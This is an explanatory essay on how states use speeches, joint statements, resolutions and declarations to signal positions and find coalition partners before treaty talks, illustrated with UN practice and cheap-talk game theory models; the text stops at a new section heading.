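# How states signal positions and find coalition partners before treaty negotiations, from arms control and climate to AI

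## What are states doing when they state a position before treaty talks begin?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Before drafting one, governments usually discuss it in public, often for years, through speeches, joint statements, resolutions and declarations that are not legally binding. Diplomats will still spend hours on the wording of these texts. They may be trying to change one another's minds, or they may be looking for partners, because a government that wants a treaty cannot make one alone and does not know at the outset which others want one too.

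### From a first speech to a binding text

No rule fixes the order of events, but on subjects that go through the United Nations, a few governments often begin by raising a problem in speeches. Some of them then issue a joint statement, a single text on behalf of several states. One of them drafts a resolution for the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, and gathers backers for it. An early resolution may ask only for a group of government experts to study the matter. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes such groups as frequent forerunners of wider Assembly work on new disarmament issues. If enough states want more, a later resolution contains a negotiating mandate, a formal decision by a body of states to start drafting an agreement. States mostly argue about whether to have a treaty at all until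 the mandate is adopted, and then they argue about its clauses.

Drafting ends when states adopt the treaty, which fixes its wording but binds nobody. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States can then sign, but under most multilateral treaties signing creates no positive duties, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains. A state that signs announces that it intends to join, and until it decides whether to ratify, it must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification makes the treaty binding on that state. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

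The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, is one example of the pace of treaty-making. States voted on its mandate in 2009, met to negotiate in July 2012 and March 2013, and adopted the text that April. Until a state ratified the treaty, it could back out with almost no legal consequences.

### What each form of statement commits a state to

The loosest way to state a position is a speech in the General Debate, the round of addresses that opens each UN General Assembly session in September. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers give more than 90% of these speeches. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, collected 7,314 of them from 1970 to 2014. They argue that the speeches reveal more about national priorities than votes do because they don't decide anything, so a government that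 depends on a donor's aid or belongs to a voting bloc has less to fear from a speech than from a vote. A Finnish diplomat told them the debate was "the one place where states can speak their mind". In 2014, Antigua and Barbuda complained in its speech that the United States had not complied with a World Trade Organization ruling in Antigua and Barbuda's favour. *Disunited Nations?* (2018) finds that the Greek and Turkish speeches clashed openly in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus, while the two countries' votes showed much less of their disagreement. Still, governments choose how to present themselves in these speeches, and they can say something different the next year.

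A joint statement takes a little more effort, since several governments have to agree on the wording. In July 2023 eleven states, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, issued one in a UN working group on the security of information technology. They complained about language on human rights and gender in the group's report, and reserved the right to reject provisions that conflicted with their national laws and values. The statement had no legal effect, but it showed the rest of the group which governments were likely to object together the next time such language came up.

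A state co-sponsors a draft resolution by signing on as a backer before the UN General Assembly acts on it. *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to Assembly decision-making, equates co-sponsorship with strong support, and co-sponsors have a say over revisions to the text. However, sponsors may not explain their vote on the resolution, so they lose that chance to put reservations on the record (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann 2017, *The GA Handbook*). A draft can still attract many co-sponsors. In 2022 Liechtenstein tabled a text under which the Assembly holds a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto. The UN press office counted 83 co-sponsors, including three of the five permanent members.

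Seabra and Mesquita (2022), in *Beyond roll-call voting*, tracked sponsorship of resolutions from 2009 to 2019. They treat an early signature as a sign that a government gives the subject priority, and a late one as weaker evidence of this. They also distinguish two motives for sponsoring a text, its expected effect and the state's relations with the other sponsors. Some states, they note, support resolutions against the death penalty while using it at home, so a signature is not necessarily a promise.

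A recorded vote lists every participating state as for, against or abstaining. On 26 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's economic committee adopted a text on information technology and development by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) names the states in each group. Voting yes does not oblige a state to act, because Assembly resolutions are recommendations except on payments to the UN's own budgets. According to Seabra and Mesquita, only 20 to 30 percent of resolutions go to a vote, and contentious subjects are overrepresented among them. Disarmament is one such subject, and in 2025 the committee that handles it voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted.

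A state's explanation of vote, a short speech before or after the vote, often reveals more than the vote does. In July 2017 the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its delegate recalled having warned at the start of the session that the country could not sign anything that conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification or undermined the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft did not meet those criteria. Other delegations had known for weeks, quite precisely, what the Netherlands would need in order to vote yes. When there is no vote, states can explain their position in the same way, or go further and dissociate themselves from the outcome, as Russia did from a 2023 framework on ammunition.

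An open declaration, finally, is a published text that other states may endorse after its launch. One example is the Finnish-Norwegian *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. States can issue a declaration without a forum or an agenda item, and they often choose the word "declaration" to show that they don't intend it to be binding. Because no state has to respond, one that hasn't endorsed the text may have refused, or a ministry may not have dealt with the invitation yet.

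### Consensus forums and majority forums

How much a stated position matters depends on how the forum makes decisions. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no state objects. This is weaker than unanimity, since a state can record its disagreement with parts of a text and still let it pass. Roughly 80 percent of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. But any member can ask for a vote, and then a majority decides (two thirds on peace and security and a few other questions).

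The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva decides only by consensus, and it has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, makes its main objection to members' use of the consensus rule to keep negotiations from starting. The last treaty the Conference negotiated, the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, was adopted only because Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly for a vote.

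Consensus also failed for the Arms Trade Treaty, as some states had feared. The United States, the world's biggest arms exporter, had demanded a negotiating mandate that required consensus. Reaching Critical Will (2009), a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, noted that ten delegations worried about this requirement in their explanations of vote, partly because it would give every state a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used their vetoes to block the treaty. Kenya circulated a resolution almost at once, as Reaching Critical Will (2013) reported, and on 2 April the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

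The usefulness of a list of supporters depends on how decisions are made. Where a majority can decide, a sponsor needs to know how many states will say yes, so the list comes close to a forecast of the result. The sponsor learns little from a long list if one objection can block a decision, because the outcome then depends on the least willing state, which may not need to speak. Ebo and Prizeman observe that governments can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is.

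### Four uses of a statement

A government may state its position early to find partners, hoping that states that already want roughly the same thing will respond. This is called partner-finding. If enough states respond, the result is a coalition, a set of states that coordinate their positions or act together on one issue.

A state that announces a position may be trying to persuade other states, which means changing what they want or believe about the issue. Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi (2025), in *Words to unite nations*, describe speakers in the UN General Debate as trying to persuade as well as revealing their positions. There is evidence of this intention. After George W. Bush set out the case for war with Iraq in the 2002 debate, Tony Blair sent him a memo praising "a brilliant speech", and Baturo and colleagues take the speech to have been part of a joint American and British strategy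 to build support for intervention. The memo doesn't show, however, whether any support came from governments that the speech persuaded or from governments that were already half willing.

States also address audiences at home. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017) likens the General Debate speech to the state-of-the-union address that a head of state gives to parliament, and notes that speakers bring domestic issues into it. A leader who calls for a treaty in New York may want little more than news coverage at home.

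The fourth use is to stake out a bargaining position. In a consensus forum any delegation can object, and the United Nations guide to decision-making says many use this power to extract concessions. A state seeking concessions has reason to sound harder to please than it is. Where a vote is possible, it risks overdoing this, because the majority may lose patience, call the vote and withdraw the concessions it had offered.

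A single speech can serve several of these ends. In 2012 Barack Obama told the UN General Assembly that the United States would do what it must to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. A year later he offered diplomacy, and within hours Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, spoke of compromise too. The two governments were holding secret talks and hardly needed speeches to reach each other, so the speeches were presumably meant partly for allies and sceptics at home.

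The central hypothesis, to be tested against the record, is that until a negotiating mandate exists, public statements mainly help states find others willing to act with them, and only secondarily change minds. This has some initial plausibility, since there is no draft treaty to bargain over at that stage and a sponsor's practical problem is to get other states to sign on. One reason to doubt it is that many governments have no settled view on a new subject, and those governments ought to be the easiest to persuade.

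### Players, types, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to keep partner-finding and persuasion apart. Take two states, A and B, that could launch a treaty together. They are the players. Each must decide whether to prepare, which means spending money and political credit on a draft, or to wait. Each is either keen on the treaty or reluctant. That is its type: what a state privately knows about itself, here mainly how much it wants a treaty and what it would pay for one. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose the payoffs are these:

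| Type and choice | The other state prepares | The other state waits |
|---|---|---|
| Keen, prepares | 4 | −2 |
| Keen, waits | 0 | 0 |
| Reluctant, prepares | −1 | −3 |
| Reluctant, waits | 0 | 0 |

A reluctant state does better by waiting, whatever the other state does. A keen state wants to prepare, but only if the other does too. Suppose states A and B are both keen, but each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is. If A prepares, it can expect at best ¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets by waiting. So A waits, B waits for the same reason, and they end up without a treaty that both want. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

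Preparing starts to pay for A once it puts the chance that B is keen, and will therefore prepare, above one in three. A public statement could get it there. Position signaling is the name for this: stating a preference in public so that others learn the speaker's type. If B says it wants a treaty and A believes it, and the same happens in the other direction, both can prepare and collect 4. Nobody's wishes have changed along the way. Every number in the table is what it was, and only A's and B's estimates of each other have moved. Persuasion would look different: B starts out reluctant, and A's arguments give it the payoffs of a keen state. (Even between two states that know they are both keen, waiting remains an equilibrium, since neither wants to prepare alone. Information makes the better outcome possible without guaranteeing it.)

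In the example, a reluctant state has no reason to lie, because it gains nothing by sounding keen. That changes if a reluctant B that waits gets 1 instead of 0 whenever A prepares, perhaps because it enjoys some of the benefit of A's work without contributing to it. B would then want A to go ahead, and would have every reason to make the same warm speech as a keen state. B gives up nothing by making the speech, and A cannot check whether it is true. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and A has much less reason to believe it because A knows what B stands to gain.

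## When can words that cost nothing carry information?

A listener who knows that the speaker might gain by lying can still believe some of what it hears. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more it can safely believe. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled this mathematically in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and most later work on cheap talk builds on their model.

### A speaker with a known bias

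Their model has a sender, who knows something and sends a message about it, and a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Suppose the sender is state B, and that it knows how much it would pay for a treaty, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a great deal). Call this number t. State A is drafting the treaty and has to choose how ambitious to make it, on the same scale. A considers every value of t equally likely, and wants the ambition of the draft, y, to match t, because a weaker draft wastes B's goodwill and a stronger one drives B away. B would like a draft slightly more ambitious than it would pay for, perhaps because it expects others to cover the difference. Its ideal is t + b, where b is a bias that both states know about. Each state loses the square of the distance between the draft and its own ideal, so A's payoff is −(y − t)² and B's is −(y − t − b)². (Duke University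 (2025) teaches the same model with a manager who wants to invest more than the shareholders do.)

If b = 0.1, for example, B can't credibly report t exactly. If A believed exact reports, a B of type 0.3 would claim 0.4 to get its ideal draft. A would learn to subtract 0.1, B would then claim 0.5, and so on. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that vagueness can solve this problem. If A believes only a few broad claims, any exaggeration available to B may move the draft too far past B's ideal to be worth making.

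So let B say either "modest" or "ambitious", with every type below some cut c saying "modest" and every type above it saying "ambitious". After "modest", A knows that t lies between 0 and c, and its best draft is in the middle, at c/2. After "ambitious", its best draft is at (1 + c)/2. This is an equilibrium only if a B exactly at the cut doesn't care which word it uses, so its ideal has to lie halfway between the two drafts:

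c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = 0.3, and drafts at 0.15 and 0.65. A B of type 0.3 would ideally have 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both drafts. A B of type 0.2 would ideally have 0.3, which is 0.15 away from the modest draft and 0.35 away from the ambitious one, so it admits to being modest even though it would like a bit more than it gets.

Because B is always tempted to overstate, "modest" is more precise than "ambitious". It covers three tenths of the scale, while "ambitious" covers the other seven. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times B's bias (4b), which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long, so B can't make its message any finer. With a bias of 0.05, there would be room for three. Even the coarse message helps both A and B, reducing A's average squared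 error from 0.083 to 0.031 and B's average loss by the same amount.

For any bias, the two-message cut is at ½ − 2b. It slides down as b grows and reaches 0 at b = 0.25, where no type is left to say "modest". From there on A learns nothing, drafts at 0.5 whatever B says, and would be foolish to do otherwise. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist in general, and supplied a correct one.)

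### Babbling

Game theorists call this last outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore messages and speakers therefore have no reason to make them informative. Every game of cheap talk has one, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one. The applicant would enjoy the demanding job if she is able and hate it if she isn't, so she has no reason to lie. But if the firm ignores what she says, she may as well say anything, and then the firm loses nothing by ignoring her.

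Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They say this rests largely on introspection, but it seems right for the applicant. If the demanding job also pays better and every applicant wants it, she would claim to be able whether or not she was, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Babbling can therefore happen because the incentives leave no alternative, or merely because people have stopped listening. The second could happen to governments that have sat through years of ritual speeches, even if some of them want the same treaty.

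### Announcing a plan

In Crawford and Sobel's model, only the receiver acts. Two states that might launch a treaty both have to act, and each wants to know what the other will do. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied this problem with two firms considering whether to enter a market with room for only one. Rasmusen (2001) explains in *Notes on Item 30* that if one firm says "in" and the other says "out", both know which firm will enter. If both say "in", they still don't know which one will enter.

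Suppose states A and B sponsor rival drafts but both want a common text. The state whose draft they choose gets 2, the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they back different drafts. Without talk or anything to mark one state as the leader, each backs its own draft two times in three in equilibrium, and they back the same text 44% of the time. Now suppose both announce a choice at once, follow the announcements if they match, and otherwise choose with the same odds as before. Each then announces its own draft four times in five, and their chance of a common text rises to 62%. More rounds of talk raise this chance slightly, but never above two in three. Farrell shows more generally that cheap talk produces some coordination, but never complete coordination if there is even a small conflict over which outcome to choose. Farrell and Rabin add that a fixed convention about who decides may then work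 better than talking.

There are two tests for whether to believe an announced plan. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who means it would want it to be believed. "I'm off to the restaurant on the corner", said between friends who want to eat together, passes both tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by shirking whatever the other does, a promise to work hard fails both, so talking can't help the two sides cooperate.

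The hard case is an announcement that passes only the first test. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, raised it with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin name the hunters Artemis and Calliope, and give these payoffs (Artemis's first):

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
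|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope believes that Artemis will hunt stag, she will hunt stag too, and Artemis will then want to do the same. But suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she gets 8 if she hunts rabbits alone and only 7 if Calliope hunts them too. Artemis would say "stag" whatever she planned, so Aumann concluded that the word carries no information. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help the two hunters coordinate considerably, and early laboratory evidence tended to support them.

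Aumann's worry is more serious when the players are unsure of each other's type. Baliga and Morris (2002) show this in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* with two firms that each earn 100 if both invest. Investing costs a low-cost firm 90 and a high-cost firm 110, so a high-cost firm never invests. Both firms know that firm 2 has low costs, and firm 1 has low costs with probability ⅘. Without talk, firm 2 can expect at best ⅘ × 10 + ⅕ × (−90) = −10 from investing, so neither firm invests, although both would probably gain if both did.

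When firm 1 can speak, the outcome depends on how firm 2's investment affects firm 1's payoff. If the investment lowers that payoff by one unit, a high-cost firm 1 doesn't want to trigger it and admits that its costs are high. A low-cost firm 1 says its costs are low, firm 2 believes it, and both invest. If the investment raises firm 1's payoff by one unit, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 to invest anyway and claims to have low costs. Firm 2 expects this, so there is no equilibrium in which either firm invests. The reluctant state that gets 1 when its neighbour prepares a treaty and 0 when it doesn't has the same incentive as this high-cost firm to misrepresent itself, so communication fails there too. Baliga and Morris note that only the reluctant type's temptation to lie matters. Benefiting from its partner's work doesn't make a keen state's word less credible, however large the benefit.

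### Hawks, doves and an arms race

The investment example has only two types and one speaker. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) allow a range of types and let both sides talk, and they get a more hopeful answer to Aumann.

Suppose two governments must decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither did, but for every government the worst outcome is being unarmed against an armed rival. Each knows only its own cost of building, and a few have costs so low that they would build no matter what. Those few can be enough to start an arms race. Say costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 1.2, and being the only one armed brings a gain of 0.05. Then 5% of governments always build. Governments with slightly higher costs know this and build as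 a precaution, which raises the share to 11%. That gives others a reason to build, and the share rises to 17%, then 25%, until after nine steps of this reasoning everyone builds. An arms race is certain, even though both governments would very likely have preferred to avoid one.

A government with low arming costs would not admit it by saying "hawk", because its rival would then arm. It would say "dove", as all other governments would, so the messages would carry no information. This is Aumann's point, since every type of government wants its rival to stand down. But the types also differ in how badly they want to know what the rival will do, and Baliga and Sjöström build their equilibrium on that difference.

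In the model, governments fall into three groups. The very tough build in all or nearly all circumstances, and they say "dove" in the hope of catching the rival unarmed. Normal governments, by far the largest group if the very tough are rare, find building expensive and also say "dove", because saying "hawk" would land them in more arms races. The fairly tough, who are in between, will refrain from building if they are sure that the rival will too, but they won't accept the risk of being wrong. They say "hawk". If both governments say "hawk", each learns that the other isn't very tough, and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", normal governments refrain and very tough ones build. The fairly tough thus accept more frequent arms races in exchange for certainty about what the rival will do. Because they don't say "dove", normal governments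 have only the very tough to fear after two doves, and the chain of precautionary building stops. If the very tough are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström match these strategies to historical cases. They read Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 as a sincere dove's message, which Germany met with a hawkish one. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without meaning to keep to it, as a very tough type would. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. They assigned these labels in hindsight, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. In the model, both the most and the least trustworthy governments send the friendly message, so a listener who believes it is relying on the sender probably being sincere. The unfriendly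 message identifies the sender's type quite precisely. A sponsor may therefore learn more about a government from its list of awkward conditions for supporting a treaty than from warm words.

### Bluffing in a crisis

Political scientists have debated cheap talk mainly in the context of threats of war, where it ought to be least believable. James Fearon's work in the 1990s shaped this debate. A state knows better than its adversary how willing it is to fight, and it gains if the adversary overestimates its willingness, so weak and strong states have the same reason to sound resolute. On this view, a threat conveys information only if it costs something, for instance because the state has mobilised troops or because its leader would look weak at home if they backed down. Fearon was fairly cautious, writing that "it remains unclear whether cheap talk is important in international disputes".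 Others went further, concluding that diplomacy before bargaining can't affect how a crisis turns out.

Anne Sartori argued in work published in 2002 and 2005 that concern for reputation can make threats informative. A state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince others next time, so it has reason to save its threats for the issues it cares about. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, accepts that reputation matters but describes a case that it can't explain. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, privately and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany had moved no troops and made no public commitment, and its wording was too vague for anyone to catch it in a bluff. Yet Russia expected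 Germany to support Austria from then on, and a Russian diplomat said the warning was why Russia gave up the idea of declaring war.

Trager argues that, besides giving in or standing firm, a threatened state can look for other allies, build up its army, or become less helpful on unrelated matters. Germany's answer cost nothing to give, but if Russia believed it, Russia might do any of these things. A Germany that cared little about Austria wouldn't have taken that risk for the sake of a bluff.

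The same mechanism can keep a resolute state quiet. If the state expects a warning to make its adversary prepare for war, it may prefer to say nothing and catch the adversary unprepared, so silence is poor evidence of indifference. Some wars in Trager's model happen because a state withholds a warning for this reason, although the adversary would have given way if warned.

Ramsay (2011), in *Cheap Talk Diplomacy, Voluntary Negotiations, and Variable Bargaining Power*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. States in this model talk first and then choose between fighting and bargaining. The bargaining can have more than one equilibrium, so talk can help states coordinate on one. Talk can also reveal information and change the probability of war, both of which the standard model rules out.

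These results show that costless diplomacy can matter between adversaries, but not how often it does. Trager's is the most persuasive because it includes a case where the usual explanations seem to fail. A government looking for treaty partners has an easier task than Germany had in 1876, since at least some of its listeners would be glad to learn that it means what it says.

### Where talk fails

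Interests can diverge so far that no message is informative. Wolitzky gives two examples: games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and games in which the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the facts are. Many appeals for support look like the second kind. If a sponsor wants every government to back its draft whether or not the draft would suit them, governments learn nothing from the sponsor's assurance that it will.

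Talk can also fail between states whose interests mostly agree. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) suppose that two countries are unsure which situation they are in. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if military technology favours attack, and in a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the technology. A country whose reading clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma won't cooperate. A country whose reading is slightly more favourable to defence fears that its rival's is less favourable, so it doesn't cooperate either, and the fear spreads to countries with still more favourable readings, as in the arms race. No country ends up cooperating, even if both are certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain of it too, because they are still uncertain at some further level of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

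Speeches don't solve this problem. If only one country can talk, and it has a finite number of messages to choose from, the outcome doesn't change. Letting both countries send one of two messages doesn't help either, under conditions that Acharya and Ramsay specify. Their model differs from Baliga and Sjöström's because both countries are unsure about facts that they share, rather than about each other's costs. States that can't agree on whether inspectors would detect cheating, for example, may be closer to Acharya and Ramsay's model. A published study that they all accept might help them more than declarations of goodwill, because their problem starts with each reading the facts differently.

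Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, find another limit. In their model, both players have private information, and each player's action affects the other. If there were no limits on their actions, each could offset whatever the other did, and neither would gain by misleading the other. But a state can't contribute less than nothing to a common effort. Given that limit, full honesty is impossible when one side's contribution replaces the other's, as with public goods. In that case, if neither side's action affects the other very much, talk conveys no information. Talk can convey more when one side's action makes the other's more attractive, although limits on actions can prevent this too. Launching a treaty arguably fits the second case, because a draft with several sponsors is more worth sponsoring. Paying for what the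 treaty requires is closer to the first. Governments' statements may therefore be a better guide to whether they want a treaty than to what they will contribute to it.

Across these models, costless words carry information to the extent that the speaker's and listener's interests overlap, and they get vaguer as the overlap shrinks. This suits finding partners, since likely partners are the states whose interests overlap most, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. In Crawford and Sobel's model, t could equally be the danger of a weapon, which the sender has studied and the receiver hasn't. A believable message would then change the receiver's view of the weapon, but it would have to come from a state that wants nearly the same things.

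## How can a public statement help a state find partners?

Most of the models so far have only two players, but a treaty usually needs more. Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, a rule that is especially common for global environmental problems, according to *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*. So a government considering a treaty has to guess how many others are interested, and public statements let it count them. A hypothetical example with five states shows how this count can help and how it can go wrong.

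### Five states, three needed

As in the two-state example, each state is keen or reluctant and knows only its own type. The effort succeeds if at least three states invest money and political credit in it. Investing costs 3, whether or not the effort succeeds. Success is worth 5 to a keen state that has invested, and nothing to a reluctant one. Each state believes that each of the others has a 0.4 probability of being keen, independently of the rest.

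A keen state that can't talk to the other four needs at least two of them to be keen. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.525. Even if every other keen state invests, the state's expected payoff from investing is 5 × 0.525 − 3 = −0.38. So it waits, and so do the other keen states, even though each has enough willing partners more than half the time.

Suppose all five states announce honestly, at the same time, whether they are keen. A keen state then invests only if at least two others are keen, so it never wastes the 3. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 with probability 0.525, or 1.05 on average, all of which comes from knowing how many others are keen.

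In this example, no state gains by misstating its position. The reluctant states again have no reason to claim support, and if only investors benefit, a keen state has no reason to hide its support. But a ban on a dangerous weapon may protect everyone, and then a keen state might stay quiet and hope that three others invest. It would get the full 5 for free whenever at least three of the other four were keen. That has a probability of 0.179, so hiding is worth 5 × 0.179 = 0.90 on average, less than the 1.05 it can expect from declaring its support. Hiding is worth less because the state's silence is too likely to leave the group one investor short.

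This changes if keen states are common. If the probability that a state is keen is 0.6, an honest keen state gets 2 × 0.821 = 1.64 and one that hides gets 5 × 0.475 = 2.38. The two payoffs are equal at a probability of about 0.45. Keen states therefore have more reason to free-ride when the treaty is popular, so a short list of supporters may understate how many there are.

These figures assume that if at least three states announce support, all of them invest. With four or five supporters, each would rather be the one that drops out. They could instead draw lots to choose the three that invest. An honest keen state would then get 1.20 at the lower probability and 2.06 at the higher one. Hiding would still get it 0.90 and 2.38, so honesty remains better at the lower probability and hiding at the higher one.

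*Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020) analyses a more general model in which nobody can rely on such an arrangement. In this model, talk works very well for a club good, which only contributors enjoy, if there are enough rounds of it. Everyone who would contribute if all the others did starts by signaling support, and drops out later if too few others remain. For example, four of five states might signal support. One needs all five to take part, two need two partners each, and one needs a single partner. Each sees three other supporters, so the state that needs all five withdraws. The remaining three still see two other supporters each and go ahead. States lose nothing by signaling support at first, so no possible coalition is missed. If contributions are binding from the start, every equilibrium misses some possible coalitions.

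For a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute, Chang finds that talk carries no information. Everyone benefits when others contribute, and signaling support encourages them to, so everyone signals support. The five-state example avoids this only because its reluctant states don't care whether the treaty succeeds. That is a strong assumption, because real governments that won't contribute to a treaty may still want it to succeed.

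Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, tested a small version of this problem in the laboratory. Each of three players had an endowment that the others didn't know, and all three benefited if two of them contributed. When the players could first exchange a yes-or-no message, they relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent.

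### How support inflates

In the version where only investors benefit, suppose a government also gains 0.2 from sounding supportive, through a good headline or the thanks of campaigners, for example. A reluctant state can get this benefit without ever investing. If every reluctant state does this, every list of supporters has five names and a keen state learns nothing from it. The keen state again expects −0.38 from investing, so nobody invests.

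The damage starts well before that point. Suppose half of the reluctant states announce support for the publicity. Then 70% of states announce support, and the probability that a supporter is really keen is 4/7. A keen state needs a 60% chance of success to break even. If it sees two other supporters, the chance that both are keen is only 33%. If it sees three, the chance that at least two are keen is 60.6%, which is barely enough. So it now takes four supporters to start the effort instead of three. If three states are keen and no other state announces support, they will fail to act, although the treaty needs only those three. Three supporters stop being enough once about one in five reluctant states announces support, and even five aren't enough once more than about five in six do.

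A government can exaggerate the case for a treaty as well as its own support for it. In *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox, De Geest and colleagues study a game in which each player has private evidence about the return on contributing and sends the group a message before deciding. Players gain by overstating the return, because this gets others to contribute. A bigger group contains more people to mislead, but any one message is less likely to change their decisions, so the temptation to exaggerate doesn't simply grow with group size. So a sponsor's alarming account of a danger may be sincere, or it may be a way to get others to contribute.

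### One statement, two audiences

A public statement also reaches people the speaker would rather have told something else. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two situations is real and talks to two receivers, either separately or together. Each receiver then acts on what she believes.

A government can sometimes make a credible statement in public that it couldn't make in private. For example, it may want prospective treaty partners to think it is keen, whether or not it is, because they will then consult it on the draft. It may also want its own arms manufacturers to think it is reluctant, so that they keep investing. In private it would tell each group what it wanted that group to believe, so neither should believe it. In public it has to tell both groups the same thing. Suppose that a keen government gains 3 with the partners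 and loses 1 with the manufacturers by telling the truth rather than lying, and that a reluctant one gains 3 with the manufacturers and loses 1 with the partners. Either way, telling the truth is worth 2 more than lying, so both groups can believe the public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own example is a politician who wants votes from both liberals and conservatives and therefore can't credibly side with either group in private.

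An extra audience can also prevent honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A government might be frank with its partners in private, but if a powerful ally would punish it for supporting the treaty by more than those partners could make up, its public statements will sound sceptical whatever it really wants. Farrell and Gibbons apply this to treaty negotiations, warning that making every statement public might leave "only vacuous posturing".

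In a model where the sender has two possible types, a sender who would be honest with each audience in private will be honest in public too. McLean (2008) shows in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that with three types, talk can be informative with both audiences in private but uninformative in public. Governments differ in more than two ways, so their public statements may be less honest than their private ones.

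A sender may also prefer to reveal nothing, even if its audiences would believe what it said. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants both to stay. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, so the boss says nothing. A government is in much the same position when both supporters and opponents of a treaty are courting it.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. They made ten comparisons between games with one receiver and games in which a second receiver heard the same message. In all ten, senders became more truthful, became less truthful or stayed the same, as the theory predicts. Receivers adjusted their trust as predicted in eight. They tended to judge the sender by its relationship with them and partly overlook the other receiver, though less so with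 practice. Diplomats have far more practice than these students, but they could make the same mistake when a speech seems to be addressed to them.

A second audience can even make a promise believable to an adversary. In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (2015), Trager considers a state that promises to support a smaller one in a dispute. The smaller state may become bolder and start a war that its protector has to join or sit out. A protector that didn't mean to fight would have reason to avoid this risk, so the adversary can believe the promise, even if the protector made it in private. Trager finds that this works only if the two states' interests are close enough, and only if the protector is strong but not so strong that the adversary would give in. Something similar may happen, with much less at stake, when a large government encourages a small one to introduce a draft resolution,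 because the large one has to support it publicly if the small one goes ahead.

### Making signals scarce

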